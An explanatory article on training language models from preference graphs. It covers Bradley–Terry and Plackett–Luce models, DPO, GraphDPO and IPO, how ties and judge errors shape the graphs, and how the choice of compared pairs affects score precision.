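# Preference graphs: training language models on comparisons among many responses

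## Pairwise feedback and the basic ideas of a directed graph

A large language model first learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. After this training alone, it is awkward to use because it often continues a question instead of answering it. Developers therefore train it further, in stages called post-training. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, distinguishes three kinds: instruction tuning, where the model learns to imitate good answers; preference tuning, where it learns from judgments about which answers are better; and reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the result.

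Preference tuning exists because good answers are easier to recognize than to define. Someone who can't say what makes a poem good can usually say which of two poems they like more. The standard item of data is therefore a pair of responses (complete answers) to the same prompt (the user's request), with a label on the better one.

A prompt often has more than two responses, and the judgments about them are then related. If A beat B and B beat C, that is evidence about how A and C compare. A *preference graph* has a dot for each response and an arrow from the better to the worse response in every compared pair.

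### Where the comparisons come from

Pairwise feedback originally came from people. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to compare outputs for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Pairs of labelers agreed on about 73% of comparisons.

A cheaper source is a *judge*, a language model that receives the prompt, two responses and written instructions, and outputs which response is better. A widely used version of the instructions also allows a tie. Lambert puts the 2026 price of a preference label at a dollar or more from a human and under a cent from a language model. But judges can be biased. GPT-4, for example, tends to favor longer answers and answers that resemble its own.

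For code and mathematics, feedback can also come from a *verifier*, a program that applies a fixed test, such as whether the final number is right or what share of unit tests the code passes. A verifier scores each response separately, but any two responses with different scores give a comparison.

Some datasets are built without judging the responses. For each pair, the developers of the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 used a response from Qwen 3 32B as the better one and a response from the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B as the worse one.

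Most developers keep only the direction of a preference, whatever its source. If annotators grade responses from 1 to 5, developers usually record a pair graded 5 and 2 the same way as a pair graded 3 and 2, with one response chosen and the other rejected. For Llama 2, Meta added a term to the reward model's training loss to account for the size of the gap, but it dropped the term for Llama 3 because the gains had shrunk.

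### From verdicts to scores

Training needs a link between a verdict and a number. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. Each response $i$ has a score $r_i$, and the chance that $i$ beats $j$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(i \succ j)=\sigma(r_i-r_j),\qquad \text{with}\quad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The sign $\succ$ means "beats". The model works like a lottery in which each response holds $e^{\text{score}}$ tickets, and its chance of winning is its share of the tickets. With scores of 2 and 1, the stronger response wins 73% of the time; with a lead of 3, it wins 95%. Adding 100 to both scores doesn't change these probabilities, so the scores have no natural zero. The model lets the weaker response win sometimes, which suits noisy labelers. It also makes the strong assumption that all the responses to a prompt fall on a single line from worse to better.

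In the classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use this formula to fit a *reward model*: a language model with a new final layer that outputs one number for a prompt and response. For a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $x$ is the prompt and log is the natural logarithm. If the chosen response leads by 1, the loss is 0.31. If it trails by 1, the loss is 1.31. Training adjusts the reward model to make the average loss small.

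The language model then trains against the reward model. It writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The goal has two parts:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big).$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability for the *reference model*, usually a frozen copy from before this stage. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models differ, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for differing. Without that penalty, the language model could produce strange text on which the reward model is no longer accurate, or repeat a few high-scoring answers.

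### Direct Preference Optimization

RLHF is laborious, with at least two models to train and constant sampling. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from the fact that the two-part goal above has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

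The best possible model takes the reference model's probabilities, scales each one up or down according to the reward, and divides by $Z(x)$ so that they sum to one. $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which makes it very expensive even to estimate. But the equation also works backwards. Solved for the reward, it becomes

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

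The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the awkward term $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for both and cancels. What remains is the *log-ratio score*,

$$s_\theta(x,y)=\beta\big(\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big),$$

and the DPO loss is the reward-model loss with this score put in:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w)-s_\theta(x,y_l)\big).$$

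Here is one pair, with invented numbers and $\beta=0.1$:

| | Log-probability, reference model | Log-probability, model in training | Log-ratio score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response | −60 | −53 | 0.7 |
| Rejected response | −40 | −45 | −0.5 |

The scores differ by 1.2, so the model's implied probability that the chosen response wins is $\sigma(1.2)=0.77$, and the loss is 0.26. At the start of training both scores were zero, so the implied probability was 0.50 and the loss was 0.69. Rafailov and colleagues show that DPO weights each pair by the implied probability that the rejected response wins. That probability has fallen from 0.50 to 0.23, so the pair now has less effect on training. When they removed this weighting, the language model could degenerate.

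The rejected response is still far more probable than the chosen one, with a log-probability of −45 against −53. This is not an error, because a long answer has a low probability simply from having many words. The log-ratio score measures how far training has moved a response's probability from its starting value. The loss can therefore fall while both responses become less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls faster. Lambert notes that this often happens.

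$Z(x)$ cancels only when the responses being compared answer the same prompt. *Relative Preference Optimization* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also compares responses to different prompts, so the $Z(x)$ terms no longer cancel. It handles the remaining difference approximately, by giving less weight to comparisons between unrelated prompts. A preference graph over the responses to a single prompt avoids the problem.

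Lambert interprets the head-to-head studies as showing that reinforcement learning still does slightly better than DPO. Developers continue to use DPO widely because it is simple and the choice of data often matters more than the choice of algorithm.

### Four to nine responses at a time

Ouyang and colleagues already asked their labelers to rank between 4 and 9 responses per prompt at once, to gather comparisons faster. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36.

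They found that these pairs do not behave like independent evidence. When they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfit within a single pass, fitting the particular training examples too closely and predicting new comparisons less well. With nine responses, each response appears in eight pairs, so shuffling could produce eight separate updates from the same text. They instead kept all the pairs from one ranking in the same batch and averaged their losses. This stopped the overfitting and considerably improved accuracy on held-out comparisons. Training also took less computation, because the reward model had to process each response only once and could use the resulting score in every pair.

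The labeling interface encouraged ties when two responses seemed equally good, but training discarded them, which lost some information. Although the pairs from a ranking were now grouped together in training, the loss was still an average over separate pairs.

The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a single event. It imagines someone who picks the best response from the full set, then the best of those that remain, and so on. At each step the chance of picking a response is proportional to $e$ raised to its score. If $\tau(1)$ is the response in first place, $\tau(2)$ the one in second place and so on, the probability of the whole ranking is

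$$P(\tau)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{e^{r_{\tau(k)}}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{r_{\tau(j)}}}.$$

For example, three responses A, B and C might have scores 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. A comes first with probability 7.39/11.11 = 0.665. Once A is removed, B comes next with probability 2.72/3.72 = 0.731, and C comes last. The ranking A, B, C therefore has probability 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486. The reverse ranking has probability 0.024, and the probabilities of all six possible rankings add up to one.

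With two responses, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. When Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO, they also derived a version for full rankings, with log-ratio scores in place of rewards. Starling, an early family of open models, used a loss of this type. But the formula requires a complete ranking without ties, which real comparisons do not always provide.

### Nodes, arrows and orders

Suppose four programs answer the same coding prompt, and a verifier runs four unit tests on each. Program A passes all four tests, B passes only tests 1 and 2, C passes only tests 3 and 4, and D passes none. One program counts as better than another if it passes every test the other passes and at least one more.

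Each program is a *node* of the graph. Each preference is an *edge*, an arrow from the better program to the worse one. The five edges are A→B, A→C, A→D, B→D and C→D. B and C have no edge between them because each passes tests that the other fails. A *path* is a route that follows the arrows, such as A→B→D. A *cycle* is a path that returns to its start. This graph has no cycles, so it is a *directed acyclic graph*, or DAG.

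The preferences are also *transitive*, meaning that whenever one program beats a second and the second beats a third, the first beats the third. For example, A beats B, B beats D, and A also beats D. A transitive relation in which nothing beats itself is a *partial order*. It may leave some pairs undecided, as this one does with B and C. If a reader finds B's code clearer than C's and adds the edge B→C, every pair is decided and the relation becomes a *total order*, A, B, C, D. The Plackett–Luce formula needs a single ranking, which did not exist until this edge was added.

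Being acyclic is a weaker condition than being transitive. If nobody had compared A with D directly, the edge A→D would be missing and the graph would no longer be transitive. It would still be acyclic, and the path through B would still put A ahead of D. The nodes of any acyclic graph can be arranged in a row with every edge pointing forward, so they can always be given scores that agree with every edge.

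A reversed edge is more harmful than a missing one. Suppose a judge compares A with D and picks D, whose code does not work, because its commentary is long and confident. The edge A→D becomes D→A, and the graph now contains the cycle A→B→D→A. No set of scores can agree with all three edges, because A would have to score above B, B above D, and D above A. A cycle can also arise without a bad verdict, because majority votes can form one even when every voter's own ranking is consistent. This is known as a Condorcet cycle.

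Ordinary DPO would treat the five original edges as five separate training pairs. In *Beyond Pairs*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue that this discards transitivity and makes much of the supervision redundant. They propose GraphDPO, which trains on the whole graph at once. This raises the questions of how much a model loses when developers split a preference graph into pairs, and how training should handle a graph with cycles, which no set of scores can satisfy.

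## How several responses become a preference graph

A developer builds the preference graph for a prompt by sampling K responses from a language model, collecting judgments on them and drawing the edges. The hardest decision is how to handle pairs without a winner.

### Sampling and judging

A preference graph needs responses that differ. A language model can answer the same prompt in different ways because it chooses each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Liu and colleagues sampled eight responses per prompt from the model in training, at a temperature of 0.8. In *Multi-Response Preference Optimization with Augmented Ranking Dataset*, Gwon, Ahn and colleagues (2024) used four responses per prompt, two from the model they wanted to train and two from GPT-3.5-turbo, all at a temperature of 1.

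The shape of the graph depends on where the judgments come from. When a person ranks the responses, perhaps with ties, each response gets an edge to every response ranked below it. This graph can't contain a cycle, even if the person's real preferences do, because a ranking can't record one.

A judge that sees only two responses at a time can more easily contradict itself. *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses ten responses per question, which form 45 pairs. A judge that compares every pair gives 45 separate verdicts, which can form a cycle. Hu and colleagues ignore ties, so a tied pair gets no edge.

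When a verifier scores the responses, the developer draws an edge from each response to every lower-scoring one. The graph is always acyclic and transitive because its edges follow the order of the scores. A reward model can also provide the scores, and Gwon and colleagues used one to score and sort their four responses. Its scores are decimals that almost never tie, so two responses with scores of 2.31 and 2.30 get the same kind of edge as two with scores of 5 and 1.

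### Eight programs, three layers

Liu and colleagues give an example from APPS, a collection of programming problems with unit tests. Eight programs for one problem passed the following fractions of their tests: 1.0, 1.0, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0, 0 and 0. Programs that passed the same fraction form a *layer*. Each program has an edge to every program in a lower layer, and programs in the same layer have no edges between them.

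| Layer | Share of tests passed | Programs | Programs each one beats | Edges going out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1.0 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Middle | 0.6 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Bottom | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

That makes 21 edges. Eight programs form 28 pairs, so 7 pairs have no edge: one in the top layer and three in each of the others. A response's *dominated set* is all the responses it beats. Programs in the same layer have the same dominated set, so the training loss takes little compute.

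A verifier that only marks answers right or wrong produces at most two layers, however many responses the model writes. With three right answers and five wrong ones, the graph has 15 edges and 13 unlinked pairs. If the APPS verifier had counted a program as right only when it passed every test, the six weaker programs would have shared one layer. The graph would have lost the nine edges from the middle programs to the bottom ones, which record that passing 60% of the tests is better than passing none. When all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, the graph has no edges and the prompt contributes nothing to preference training.

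A verifier with more score levels allows deeper graphs, but the responses must also receive different scores. The APPS verifier divides each problem's tests into at most ten groups, so a problem can have up to 11 levels, and every problem has at least three. Liu and colleagues examined eight programs for each of 400 problems, written by the model before GraphDPO training. Only 17.8% of the problems had programs in three or more layers.

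They also report that 47% of the graphs had two or more layers, so more than half would have no edges. Their breakdown by depth doesn't fit this figure. It lists 329 problems with two layers, 58 with three and 13 with four or more, which adds up to all 400 problems and leaves none with one layer. The 329 probably include the problems whose programs all scored the same.

### Three reasons for a missing edge

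Two responses can lack an edge between them because they are equally good (a tie), because neither is better overall (incomparability), or because nobody compared them. In all three cases, GraphDPO draws no edge and the pair contributes nothing to the loss.

The difference matters for programs that pass different tests at the same rate. In the earlier example with four unit tests, program B passes tests 1 and 2, and program C passes tests 3 and 4. Liu and colleagues would put B and C in the same layer. Leaving out the edge between them is sensible, since the test results are no reason to train the model to prefer one program over the other.

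A layer also gives B and C identical relations to every other program. Suppose a program E passes only test 3. C passes that test and one more, so C is better than E by the strict rule from the earlier example. B and E are incomparable by that rule, because E passes a test that B fails. But B's pass rate is 0.5 and E's is 0.25, so B gets an edge to E. Ranking by pass rate assumes that all tests matter equally. That may be reasonable, but it means that GraphDPO, as tested, leaves incomparable programs unlinked only when their pass rates match.

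Layers work only if, whenever X has no edge with Y and Y has none with Z, X also has none with Z. Exact ties meet this condition, since two responses that each equal a third must equal each other. Incomparable responses can violate it. Under the strict rule, for example, C has no edge with B and B has none with E, yet C beats E. Missing comparisons can also violate it, because a judge may have compared X with Z and skipped the other two pairs. An ordinary directed acyclic graph can represent all these cases. The GraphDPO loss also works on such graphs, but Liu and colleagues ran all their experiments on layered ones.

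Merging the three cases also hides what a developer could do about each one. If a comparison is missing, the developer can ask the judge to make it. If two programs are incomparable, running the same tests again won't help until someone decides which tests matter more. A tie is already a result, and a training method could use it to keep the two responses' scores close together, but nothing in GraphDPO's loss directly does this.

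### Weights and abstention

An edge can carry a weight instead of just being present or absent. Liu and colleagues define weights between 0 and 1, with 1 for a confident preference, a fraction for a doubtful one and 0 for a missing comparison. The weight controls how much the losing response counts in the winner's part of the loss. They did not test this version. Weighting would let a developer give confident preferences more influence than doubtful ones, but a tie and a missing comparison would still look the same, because both have a weight of 0.

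Hu and colleagues weight each edge by the number of wins and add the weights when they merge several judges' graphs. If A beats B twice and loses once, the merged graph has an edge of weight 2 from A to B and one of weight 1 from B to A. This distinguishes a disputed pair from one that nobody judged, but a pair that every judge called a tie still has no edge.

Another way to handle disagreement is to leave disputed pairs unranked. *Selective Preference Aggregation* (Kadekodi, McTavish and Ustun, 2025) does this when combining the preferences of several people. Its method converts rankings, ratings and votes into pairwise preferences, then sorts the items into tiers. These tiers look like GraphDPO's layers, but items in the same tier are incomparable, and the method does not claim they are equal.

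The user of the method chooses a dissent limit $\tau$, which must be below one half. Each comparison between tiers may contradict at most a share $\tau$ of the people, and the method makes as many comparisons as it can within that limit. In an example by Kadekodi and colleagues, five people compare items A, B, C and D. All five prefer both A and B to C and D, so with $\tau=0$ there are two tiers, {A, B} and {C, D}. Overruling one person is enough to put A above B. Overruling two also separates C from D, which completes the ranking.

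To find the preferences it must not contradict, the algorithm draws an arrow from one item to another if more than a share $\tau$ of the people consider the first at least as good as the second. When people disagree enough, arrows run in both directions between two items. The algorithm then merges all items that can reach one another along the arrows into one tier, and puts the tiers in order. Any cycle ends up inside a tier, so the result is always acyclic.

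Merging can put too many responses in one tier, for the same reason that layers fail for incomparable programs. Suppose one person ranks three responses B, A, C and another ranks them A, C, B. Both prefer A to C, but they disagree about how B compares with A and with C. With $\tau=0$, the arrows therefore connect all three responses and the method puts them in one tier. This loses the unanimous preference for A over C, which a graph with the single edge A→C would have kept.

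In rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 5,000 people, Kadekodi and colleagues found no comparison on which everyone agreed, and a complete ranking required a dissent limit of 0.48. Five published rankings of 20 law schools agreed much more, giving four tiers with no dissent and 15 at the highest limit the researchers used.

The method treats a missing preference as indifference, which counts in both directions and so makes the method more likely to abstain from comparing two items. In return, any comparison it does make will still hold after the missing preferences come in. If each person judges only a few items, though, all the items may end up in one tier, which would be a serious problem for preference data collected this way.

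Kadekodi and colleagues tested whether their method gives better training labels, using small classifiers rather than a language model trained on preferences. They took five people's opinions on whether chatbot conversations were toxic, combined them in different ways, and trained a classifier on each set of labels. They compared the classifiers' predictions with the opinions of 118 other people. The average error was 39.9% with selective aggregation and 44.5% with a count of pairwise wins. This is modest evidence that respecting disagreement helps, and the task is quite unlike choosing between long responses.

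### What transitivity adds

If A is preferred to B and B to C, a developer can infer that A is preferred to C. This inference adds a new edge to the graph only if no judge has compared A with C. If a judge has already preferred A, the edge exists, and if the judge preferred C, the graph contains a cycle.

Inference is useful when comparisons are sparse. If a judge compares only neighbors in a row of five responses, its four verdicts can imply the other six. *Surprisingly popular* voting asks people what they prefer and what they think others prefer. *The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences* (2024) extends this method to cases where people rank only small subsets of a longer list. The subsets overlap so that alternatives from different subsets can be compared through the ones they share. If one subset is ranked A, B, C and another is ranked C, D, E, then A and B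 also come before D and E. But if C came first in both subsets, the overlap wouldn't show how A compares with D.

Transitivity adds no information to a graph built from scores. In the APPS example, the six edges from the top layer to the bottom one follow from the other 15, but the verifier's eight scores had already determined all 21. The graph contains less information than the scores, because it would be the same if the middle programs had passed 10% of their tests instead of 60%. Liu and colleagues used verifier scores in all their experiments, so transitivity never added an edge that the scores hadn't already determined.

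Extra edges can still change what training emphasizes, even when they add no new judgments. A developer can turn a ranking of four responses into three pairs of neighbors or into all six possible pairs. Gwon and colleagues show, using an approximation, that with neighbors alone the contributions of the two middle responses cancel out, so only the first and last responses affect training. With all six pairs, the four responses get weights of 1, 1/3, −1/3 and −1, so the middle responses count too.

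When the graph is sparse, the developer has to decide whether to add the inferred edges before training. In GraphDPO, a response's dominated set contains only the responses it has a direct edge to. If the data contain A→B and B→C but not A→C, C is missing from A's dominated set. When Hu and colleagues turn a graph into a ranking, they instead count every response that can be reached from a given one along a path, so indirect wins count as much as direct ones.

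The reliability of an inferred edge depends on the verdicts used to infer it. If each verdict is right 90% of the time and errors are independent, both verdicts on a two-step path are right 81% of the time, and all four on a four-step path are right 66% of the time. The inferred preference may still be true when a verdict on the path is wrong. The inference also requires preferences to be transitive, which Hu and colleagues assume for the true preferences behind their judges' verdicts.

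### How one error becomes many

Suppose the true order of six responses, from best to worst, is D, E, F, A, B, C. A judge compares A with B, B with C, D with E, and E with F, and gets all four right. It then compares C with D and wrongly picks C. Transitivity now puts A, B and C above D, E and F. The nine edges between these two groups, one judged and eight inferred, are all wrong.

A judged edge from one response to another also implies that every response ranked above the winner beats every response ranked below the loser. With $a$ responses above the winner and $d$ below the loser, the edge affects up to $(a+1)(d+1)$ pairs, which here is 3 × 3. An error in the middle of a long chain therefore affects more pairs than an error at the end.

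If the judge had compared all 15 pairs and made only this mistake, the other 14 edges would have been right. The mistake would also have been visible, because the wrong edge would have formed cycles such as C→D→A→C. Comparing every pair directly takes more judgments, but it can reveal an error that inference would have spread to other edges.

An error in one score can also affect many edges, and checking for cycles won't reveal it because scores never produce them. Suppose the verifier mistakenly gives a score of 1.0 to one of the three APPS programs that passed no tests. All seven of that program's pairs change. It loses the edges from the two programs that passed everything, its edges with the three middle programs reverse, and it gains edges to the two other failures. Hu and colleagues' noise model does not describe errors that change several edges together, because it gives each edge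 an independent chance of being reversed.

The opposite mistake can harm training. If one of the two perfect programs gets a score of 0 because the test run crashes, four programs rank above it instead of none. Liu and colleagues show that every response ranked above a given one adds to the pressure that lowers its score, so after a single crash, four comparisons would help lower the score of a correct program.

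## Which comparisons are made, and what scores they can determine

Even a graph without wrong edges may contain too little information to determine the scores, depending on which pairs the judge compared. We can first ignore the arrows and consider the *comparison graph*, which links any two responses the judge compared.

### Within a prompt and across prompts

Suppose a judge compares A with B and C with D, and A and C win. Scores of 1, 0, 1 and 0 for the four responses give each verdict a probability of 0.73. Scores of 1, 0, 101 and 100 give the same probabilities. We can't tell from these verdicts whether C is about as good as A or far better, because no comparison links the two pairs. Comparing B with C would link them. This is why Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, assume a connected graph. They also require the scores to sum to zero,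 which fixes the arbitrary zero point.

Judges normally compare responses to the same prompt, so each prompt has its own graph and its own unknown constant. If the best answer to a cooking question scores 3 and the best answer to a legal question scores 1, the higher score is not evidence that the cooking answer is better. These constants cancel in RLHF and DPO, but they matter if a developer uses raw scores across prompts, for example by keeping only the prompts whose best response scores above 2.

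A reward model scores responses to every prompt on what looks like one scale, because the same network produces all the scores. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Generalization in RLHF*, represent this kind of generalization with "inductive bias edges", which link responses whose rewards tend to go together in a pretrained model before anyone has judged them, for instance because they mean similar things. The theory treats one prompt at a time, though Qiu and colleagues say it extends to many. Because these links come from the network rather than from comparisons, collecting more comparisons within each prompt doesn't test whether the scale across prompts is right.

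### Ford's condition

The usual way to fit Bradley–Terry scores is *maximum likelihood*, which means choosing the scores that make the observed verdicts most probable. If A beats B in three of four comparisons, the best gap between their scores is log 3, or about 1.10, which predicts that A wins 75% of the time. If A wins all four, there is no best gap, because a larger gap always makes the verdicts slightly more probable. For example, a gap of 3 gives each win a probability of 95%, and a gap of 10 gives it 99.995%.

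Lester Ford Jr. found the general rule in 1957. Han, Luo and Xu (2026) state it in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*: a finite and unique best fit exists exactly when the directed graph of wins is *strongly connected*, meaning that a path along the arrows leads from any response to any other.

To see why, suppose the responses split into an upper and a lower group, and no response in the lower group beat one in the upper group. Raising all the upper scores by the same amount leaves the predictions within each group unchanged but makes every win of the upper group over the lower one more probable, so the fit keeps improving as the groups move apart. If the groups were never compared, moving them apart doesn't change the fit, so the scores are not unique. In a strongly connected graph, however the responses are split, at least one response in the lower group beat one in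 the upper group. Moving the groups apart makes that win less probable, which limits the gap.

An acyclic graph with two or more responses always fails the condition. Without a cycle, a walk backwards along the arrows from any response must end at a response that nothing beats, and no path leads to that response from the others. Every graph built from one person's ranking or from a verifier's scores is acyclic. Liu and colleagues train only on acyclic graphs, so the score gaps in GraphDPO have no finite best value either.

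Contradictory verdicts, on the other hand, keep the fit finite. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the graph is strongly connected and the best fit gives all three the same score. Repeated judging has a similar effect when the judge is noisy. A connected graph meets Ford's condition if, in every compared pair, each response has beaten the other at least once. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) gives a lower bound on the chance of this. For five responses, if the best beats the worst 75% of the time, judging every pair 20 times makes the chance at least 94%. That takes 200 judgments for one prompt, although the bound is cautious and fewer would often be enough.

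A developer can't guarantee finite scores just by choosing which pairs to compare. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out that a connected comparison graph is not sufficient, and that Ford's condition can be checked only after the results are known. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* explains that when the condition fails, some fitted win probabilities become 0 or 1, while others may still lie strictly between them. If A beats B and C every time while B and C split their comparisons evenly, B and C get equal scores, and A's score is infinitely far above both.

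An acyclic graph can therefore determine an order of scores but not the distances between them. If a trained reward model scores A two points above B and six points above C, something other than this prompt's verdicts must have determined the sizes of those gaps.

### What keeps the scores finite

The length of training can affect the size of a gap. The push to widen a gap weakens as the gap grows, from 0.27 at a gap of 1 to 0.007 at a gap of 5. If training adjusted a single gap directly in small steps, each further point would eventually take about 2.7 times as many steps as the one before. Stopping early leaves a moderate gap, but its size then depends partly on when the developer stopped.

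*Regularization*, a penalty on extreme values, can also create a finite optimum. For a single win, adding 0.05 times the squared score gap to the Bradley–Terry loss makes the total lowest at a gap of 1.6. A different penalty would give a different gap for the same win.

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that the KL penalty in RLHF and DPO fails to keep the language model close to the reference model when preferences are unanimous. If response A always beats response B, Bradley–Terry needs an infinite reward gap between them. The best language model then gives B a probability of zero, whatever the penalty's weight $\beta$, because a finite penalty can't offset an infinite gap.

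Small samples make this worse. If people prefer A 80% of the time, three labelers will all choose A about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51), and the data will look unanimous. Data with only one label per pair always look unanimous.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that classic RLHF is less affected by this because developers regularize the reward model, so in practice it never reaches the infinite rewards that would fit the data best. DPO has no separate reward model and so lacks this accidental protection, though a developer can still stop training early.

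Their remedy, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), replaces DPO's loss with a squared error that has a finite target. In terms of the log-ratio score $s_\theta$, the loss for one pair is proportional to

$$\big(s_\theta(x,y_w)-s_\theta(x,y_l)-\tfrac12\big)^2.$$

Under IPO's loss, the chosen response should lead by exactly one half, and a larger lead counts as an error. In the acyclic graph A→B, B→C, A→C, the three gaps can't all be one half, because the gap from A to C is the sum of the other two. The best compromise is a finite set of gaps, with 1/3 from A to B, 1/3 from B to C and 2/3 from A to C. But the loss sets the scale of these numbers, since every pair has the same target whether the winner was slightly or vastly better. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues compared IPO with DPO on small artificial choice problems. Their results support the argument about overfitting but don't show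 how much overfitting matters for a large language model.

Later variants of DPO regularize in other ways. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) lists χ²PO, which regularizes more strongly, and a version that adds ordinary training on example answers.

### How the choice of pairs affects precision

When a finite fit exists, the next concern is how accurate it is. Suppose a developer can collect 20 judgments on five responses. One option is to arrange the responses in a row and judge each neighboring pair five times, which gives a chain. Another is to judge one central response against each of the others five times, which gives a star. A third is to judge each of the ten pairs twice.

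An approximation makes these designs easier to compare. When two responses have similar scores, each judgment acts like a measurement of the gap between their scores, with a random error of variance $v$. In the Bradley–Terry model, $v$ is about 4, because a single verdict has a variance of 1/4, the win probability changes by 1/4 for each point of gap, and $(1/4)/(1/4)^2 = 4$. Averaging $m$ independent judgments of the same pair reduces the variance to $v/m$.

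Along a path, the errors add up, so the variances add. When separate paths connect the same two responses, each gives its own estimate of the score gap, and the best average of these estimates has a precision (one divided by the variance) equal to the sum of their precisions. Electrical resistances in series and in parallel combine in the same way. If each compared pair is treated as a wire with a resistance of $1/m$, the variance of a score gap is therefore $v$ times the *effective resistance* between the two responses.

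In the chain, four links separate the two ends. Each link has variance $v/5$, so the total is $4v/5$. In the star, two links separate any two outer responses, so the total is $2v/5$.

When every pair is compared, any two responses have a direct link with variance $v/2$ and three indirect routes, one through each of the other responses, each with variance $v/2+v/2=v$. By symmetry, the links among those three other responses carry no current and can be left out. The precisions add up to $2/v+3/v=5/v$, so the combined variance is $v/5$.

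| Design | Judgments | Variance, closest pair | Variance, farthest pair | Average over all ten pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 4 pairs, 5 times each | 0.2*v* | 0.8*v* | 0.4*v* |
| Star | 4 pairs, 5 times each | 0.2*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.32*v* |
| All pairs | 10 pairs, twice each | 0.2*v* | 0.2*v* | 0.2*v* |

For the two responses farthest apart, the variances for the chain, the star and all pairs are in the ratio 4 to 2 to 1. The chain is as good as the other designs for comparing neighbors, but poor for measuring the gap between the first response and the last. None of the designs is precise with so few judgments. With $v=4$, a typical error in the farthest gap is 1.8 points for the chain and 0.9 for all pairs, while a gap of one point already means a 73% win rate. Reducing the error to half a point would take 256 judgments with the chain, 128 with the star and 64 with all pairs.

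The chain gets worse relative to the all-pairs design as responses are added. With $K$ responses and the same total number of judgments, the estimated gap between the two ends of the chain has $K-1$ times the variance it would have with all pairs. The corresponding factor for a star stays at 2. Shah and colleagues found the same pattern in the total squared error of all the scores. With $N$ judgments, this error scales as $K^2/N$ for a star or for all pairs, and no design improves on that by more than a constant factor. For a chain, the worst-case error grows at least as fast as $K^3/N$.

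A graph can have many links and still produce large errors. Shah and colleagues also study a barbell, in which the responses are split into two halves, with every pair compared within each half but only one link between the halves. Its error also grows at least as fast as $K^3/N$, because every estimated score difference between responses in opposite halves depends on that link. A preference graph could take this shape if a developer collected responses from two models and mostly compared responses from the same model. In simulations, the barbell and the chain had the largest errors.

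An *expander* gives much lower error with few links. Each response has only a handful, but every group of responses has many links to the rest. The error grows as $K^2/N$, as in the all-pairs design, and an expander can be used when the budget is too small to judge every pair even once.

More exact theory supports the comparison with resistors. Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama (2019), in *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, show that, with enough repeated judgments of each pair, the relative error scales with the square root of the graph's resistance. Han and colleagues bound the error of each individual gap by two terms, one that depends on the effective resistance between the two responses and one that depends on how well connected the whole graph is. Their result applies as the number of items grows while the true scores stay within a fixed range. For five or eight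 responses, effective resistance is a useful guide to which design is better, but it does not guarantee how large the error will be.

All these results also assume that judgments are independent. A judge model run without randomness would repeat its verdict, so five judgments of one pair would give no more information than one. Most of the judgments in a chain would then be wasted, which makes spreading them over different pairs even more attractive.

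### Sorting and tournaments

A verifier scores each of the $K$ responses once, but there are $K(K-1)/2$ pairs to compare. When $K$ is large, a judge that compares responses therefore has to limit itself to some of the pairs.

| Scheme | 8 responses | 16 responses | 64 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 28 | 120 | 2,016 |
| Merge sort, at most | 17 | 49 | 321 |
| Swiss tournament | 12 | 32 | 192 |
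| Seeded or double elimination, about | 16 | 32 | 128 |

Merge sort, a standard sorting algorithm, repeatedly merges short sorted lists into longer ones. It always produces a complete ranking, and it skips any comparison whose result earlier verdicts already imply. So, as with other inferred edges, no cycle can form to reveal a wrong verdict.

A Swiss tournament keeps every response in play and pairs those with similar records. *ArenaRL* (2026) tests this and other formats in reinforcement learning for language-model agents, where the ranking of several attempts at a task guides training. Its Swiss version takes about $\log_2 K$ rounds to rank $K$ attempts, using each attempt's wins and its opponents' wins.

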